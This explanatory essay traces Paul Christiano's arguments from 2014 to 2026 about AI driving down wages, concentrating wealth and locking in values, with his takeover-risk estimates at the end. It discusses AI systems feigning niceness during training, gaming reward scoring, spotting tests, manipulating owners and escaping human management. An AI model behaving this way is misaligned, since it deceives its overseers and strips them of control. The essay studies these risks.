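People could become much richer on average while their wages collapse. Suppose output per person is $90,000, of which $60,000 goes to wages and $30,000 to the owners of capital. Output then rises tenfold, while wages fall to $10,000. A worker with an average share of the capital would now receive $900,000 a year in total, while the income of a worker with no capital would have fallen from $60,000 to $10,000.

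Helping the second person would be cheap in this example, since a 6% tax on capital income would raise over $50,000 per person. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that it would be much harder without fast growth. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, output would have to triple to keep total wages unchanged, which would take 55 years at 2% growth but less than 12 years at 10%.

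Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Both would work only if people who own nothing kept enough political influence to claim a share. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers could no longer bargain by withholding their labour because the economy would not need it. Whether falling wages will be good for people, as Christiano expects, therefore depends more on who owns the machines and whether governments redistribute the proceeds than on how far wages fall.

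### Labour-market evidence

The best-known evidence of losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The paper's first version reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. The effect was more on the number of jobs than on pay.

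A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), which Trammell and Korinek cite, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their jobs. AI chatbots had not significantly changed earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to about mid-2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They judged the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed, with some impact on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues expect most of the transition to come later. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more cautious and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

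None of these studies can settle a claim about machines that do everything. In Hanson's model, wages hold steady or rise while machines do only some jobs, so small effects today are not evidence against Christiano. Losses among young workers are only weak evidence for him, because earlier machines also eliminated particular jobs while average wages rose. The studies are more relevant to his expectation that wages will start falling well before machines can do everything, but the American study mostly found fewer jobs for young people, not lower pay.

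Evidence that machines were becoming close substitutes for labour in general would be more informative. If they were, Trammell and Korinek would expect growth to speed up and capital to take a much larger share of income. In the 2025 revision of their survey, they report that growth was not speeding up and that any increase in capital's share was modest and easy to explain in other ways. They also warn that if AI automates its own development, the change could come too quickly to show up in economic statistics much in advance.

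## Why human values might stop being the only ones that shape the future

Christiano calls his third claim more speculative than the others because it rests on the abstract idea of a goal-directed process, a force that systematically pushes the world towards some outcome. His argument has four steps.

1. Most of the processes that will shape the next 50 years have no goal. Asteroids, shifting tectonic plates and growing piles of discarded bottles all change the world, but in a more or less random direction.
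2. Human desire is the great exception. People want their children to prosper or a building to stay standing, and they do whatever they think will achieve it.
3. Goal-directed action matters more as people's abilities grow.
4. Automated decision-making could create goal-directed forces that serve no human desire.

The first three steps make Christiano optimistic. If people survive, he expects the world to end up roughly as they want it, and he thinks they want a rich and diverse future with room for other kinds of life. The fourth step worries him.

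The second step is open to question. Nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, or that larger states, more disease and stricter hierarchies should follow. Competition between societies pushed history in a consistent direction for thousands of years without having a goal, so human desires have shaped history less than Christiano suggests. However, competition has favoured societies with many people to work and fight for them, and it may stop doing so once machines can do both.

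### Firms, managers and machines

An organisation such as PepsiCo, Christiano's main example, can pursue goals that nobody shares, and it can campaign for new laws or develop technology to suit them. Even so, he would be surprised to see PepsiCo control 30% of the world's resources and use them for a mission of no interest to humans, because the company consists of people, and the law requires them to act in the interest of other people.

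A company run by machines would lose the first of these safeguards. It might still sell things people want while aiming only at profit, which is useful to society but which Christiano considers worthless in itself. Society could try to make such companies pursue profit only when doing so benefits people. Christiano thinks this sounds complicated, and he doesn't predict whether it would happen.

He also doubts that people could supervise so many machines. He imagines a minority of 7 billion humans managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. If one person in ten were a manager, each would oversee 10,000 machines. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 14 seconds per machine, or 1.4 seconds once there are 70 trillion.

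These numbers show only that people would have to delegate. The head of a large company already delegates through layers of managers, and machines could fill those layers. But then human control depends on whether the machine managers pursue their owners' goals. Christiano adds that machines' advantage over people at planning will steadily grow, so machines left to act alone will outperform machines that people manage closely.

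The third impact depends on the other two. Fast growth produces the trillions of machines. If their number started at 7 billion and grew as fast as output, it would reach 7 trillion in about 26 years at 30% annual growth, and in about 234 years at 3%. Machines also replace human workers, which lowers wages and puts machines in charge of management and investment. Slower growth would give people more time to adapt, but it would not keep machines out of those jobs.

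Christiano expects little resistance, partly because of public indifference and partly because he expects machines to make a plausible and persuasive case that they deserve equal moral standing. An increasingly cosmopolitan society would then hesitate to take back their resources, deny them rights or stop them from having antisocial values. The machines might be right about their moral standing, but a being can deserve rights even if nobody would want its values to shape the future.

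### How influence could become permanent

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano's companion essay from May 2014, starts with a deliberately simple model in which whoever controls today's resources controls whatever those resources produce. If people use 1% of the world's resources to serve some value, and everyone reinvests everything, that value's share stays at 1% forever.

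If patient people spend less than others, they gradually come to own nearly all resources. Suppose resources earn 5% a year, and a patient group that owns 1% of them reinvests all its earnings while everyone else reinvests half. The patient group would own half of everything after about 190 years. Once it owns nearly everything, the shares stop changing.

The real world doesn't work like this. Christiano thinks that's mainly because people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. He gives four more specific reasons and argues that AI could remove each of them.

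| Why influence fades today | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| Children only partly take on their parents' values | Owners or earlier machines could set the values of new machines directly |
| Owners of 1% of capital receive only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages | Owners of 1% of resources would own about 1% of the machines and receive what those machines earn |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines might gain political representation and protect the values they share |
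| Owners die, and their successors have slightly different values | A machine manager could share its owner's values exactly and be replaced by identical copies |

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose the world invests a quarter of its output. To keep 1% of all capital, an owner must make 1% of that investment, or 0.25% of world output. An owner who receives 0.3% of output can do this by reinvesting five-sixths of their income. Wages make it hard, but not impossible, to keep a share of capital. If machines did all the work and the owner received 1% of output, reinvesting a quarter of that income would be enough.

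Christiano also considers random losses. If nobody gains from them, they only slow growth. If somebody does, being in a position to gain from other people's losses is another kind of asset, and investors can buy a share of it.

Christiano calls the result a "crystallization of influence", meaning that after some point the share of resources and power behind each set of values stops changing. He thinks this is plausible but far from certain. He worries most that influence might first shift to machines with alien values and then stay there. The world could then lose most of its potential without any particular catastrophe, which he describes, borrowing from Bostrom, as ending in a "whimper" rather than a "bang".

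Crystallization requires machines to pass on their values very accurately. If 1% of resources served some value and each generation of machines lost 1% of that share, only 0.37% of resources would still serve it after 100 generations. With losses like these, values would keep drifting, and competition would help decide which of them spread. Crystallization also poses a danger besides alien values, since it could just as easily preserve the aims of a dictator.

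### Human values also change

Hanson objects that human values were never going to last anyway. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. They may arrive early enough to conflict with people who are still alive, and they would be more powerful.

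In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) applied this to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want long after its training. He objects that their argument would apply equally to any descendants changed by culture or natural selection. He considers the reply that AI might change faster, and answers that cultural change should be fast too, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the pace at which the beings themselves experience events.

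One reply is that biology limits how far human values can drift. Christiano's companion essay similarly argues that each generation has little control over the next, partly because human nature shapes them both. It adds that society seems to approach an equilibrium that hardly depends on what any one generation decides. Machines need not share human nature. Hanson sees much less difference between people and machines in this respect, because culture makes people very pliable.

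Even if Christiano is right about the facts, his argument doesn't make AI less worrying. If our descendants' values would be worthless by our standards, that is a reason to worry about drift in human values too. Crystallization would also make a bad outcome harder to correct, because later generations could no longer reject what an earlier one believed if machines with fixed values held nearly all the resources.

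### When machine values might be worth having

Christiano concedes in the 2014 essay that machines may have worthwhile values of their own. He explored this in a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, which calls an AI unaligned if it isn't trying to do what people want. He disagrees with the many people who feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks these people are imagining something like children, when it would be just as accurate to imagine firms, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the stars pursuing its own version of profit.

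*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the pessimistic view often rests on a stereotype too: the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Systems that learn from people may be less strange than that, but we can't tell from either comparison what they will value.

To show that an unaligned AI could be a good successor, Christiano describes a plan that he admits is implausible. People would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then give it control of the real world. Before doing so, they could test whether that civilisation would take the same risk for somebody else. Nobody would have designed these beings to serve us, but we might still be glad for them to inherit the future.

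In the discussion below the post, Christiano argued that an AI's goals matter much more than its experiences. An AI that fills space with conscious machines for some unrelated purpose would probably create little of moral value, because nobody would be trying to make those machines' lives good.

According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano still prefers an aligned AI. A good reason is that people who keep control can study the question and hand over power later, but once they hand it over, they may be unable to take it back. For AIs that pursue what is objectively good, an essay in Forethought's newsletter suggests a compromise in which current human values could govern the region of space around us, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. People would still need to be able to make the deal and enforce it.

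### "What failure looks like"

Christiano wrote again about the loss of human influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doesn't mention the 2014 essay there, though he says none of his concerns are new. The later essay most clearly resembles the earlier one where he imagines humanity spreading through the stars, with our current values just one force among many and not a particularly strong one.

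The post also explains how machines might end up with the wrong goals. In 2014, Christiano feared that our descendants would pursue uninteresting values that people had given machines because those values were useful and easy to specify. In 2019, he argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. For example, it can find ways to reduce reported crime, which a police force could do by suppressing complaints, but preventing crime is harder to measure.

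People could fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. But Christiano expects the system to become too complex for human reasoning, so even the fixes would depend on automated trial and error. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people would be getting richer in the meantime and might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

Christiano calls the second part of the story "going out with a bang". Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wants influence has reason to score well in order to get it. If people favour systems that seem nice, the best strategy for a system that isn't nice is to pretend to be. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from all of them failing at once. Christiano sees one reason for hope in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so they may learn the right goals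 before they are capable enough to fake them.

A reader of Hanson's 2025 post offered a more hopeful comparison, quoting the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Breeders have made most dogs friendly by not letting aggressive ones reproduce, and companies likewise choose which AIs to release. The comparison works only while people can recognise bad behaviour, and an advanced AI, unlike a dog, might work out what it is being tested for.

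### Whether law and ownership would hold

Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* is a reply to Christiano's 2019 post. Economists have long studied agents, people paid to act for others. Agents can take advantage of knowing things their employers don't, but Hanson finds nothing in that research to suggest that cleverer agents are worse for their employers, other things being equal. He expects gains and losses to grow roughly together. If an agent costs you 10 out of every 100 you make, an agent who doubles the total might cost you 20, leaving you with 180 instead of 90. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would do better with less capable ones.

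*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, examines this research in more detail. They note that the research rarely models agents more intelligent than their employers, and that its results are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Hanson is right that the models usually assume perfectly rational agents, but they usually assume the employers are perfectly rational too. The research therefore neither supports nor refutes Christiano's story.

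The young monarch is also protected by human courts and rival advisers, who can restrain a disloyal adviser, but people might lose such protections. In his 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo a handover to AI, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it, and most of them would be AI systems. AIs might not unite against people, just as clever people have never united against the rest, but people could still have little say if AIs divided into rival groups.

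Hanson also mentions the well-known worry that AIs could save the money they earn and eventually own most of the world's capital. He says this isn't what Christiano fears in the 2019 post. But it is very close to what Christiano feared in 2014, and it could happen even if all property rights were respected.

Ownership may also give people less control than it seems to. In *What failure looks like*, investors still own profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they are influencing the world. Leaders of automated institutions may likewise have formal authority without real control.

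Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's participation. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them content, and that reason weakens as machines replace them. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely, since economic power influences both politics and culture. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but their choices would matter less and less. Their argument is closer to the 2014 essay than the second half of Christiano's 2019 post is, because it doesn't require any machine to seek power or deceive anyone.

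### Christiano's position in November 2026

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened with the sentence he considered most important, which was that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

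A takeover would be an extreme form of the third impact because it would change whose goals steer society, but Christiano now emphasises harms other than a future shaped by uninteresting values. In Toronto, he said that many people could die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and that even if they survived, human self-determination would end.

Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano a week later in *Paul Christiano*, and Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. He gave the following estimates in the lecture and the interview.

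| Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | Closer to 10% than 1% | None stated |
| AI takeover | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them much |
| AI takeover | Three years | About a coin flip | Development continues as fast as possible |
| Superintelligence | One year | Perhaps 1 in 3 | Development does not slow down |

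Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than humans at almost everything. The estimates are consistent with each other. For example, a risk of about 21% a year is well above 10% and would add up to 50% over three years. But the estimates are one person's judgements, with no calculation that others could check.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of work on improving AI. In 2014, he welcomed faster growth, and this feedback loop was his first argument for expecting it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results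 in about a month.

He also worries about how companies train their models. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the concern that training rewards high scores rather than real help, so models learn to game the scoring. This is the 2019 problem of easily measured goals. Christiano told Patel that better grading would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

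Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The description fits the second half of the 2019 post well, but it fits the 2014 essay less well because the essay treated the third impact as speculative and gradual. Christiano now sees a severe risk within 6 to 12 months. The gradual loss of influence he described in 2014 could still happen, but a takeover might come first.

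He has also become less optimistic that prevention would require little sacrifice. In 2014 he thought it possible to regulate machines' values without giving up much, but that requires a reliable way to give machines the right values, and he doesn't think one exists yet. According to Constantin, he now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly 6 to 12. Otherwise, if the companies later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their work and race ahead. This pause would delay some of the growth he had hoped to keep.
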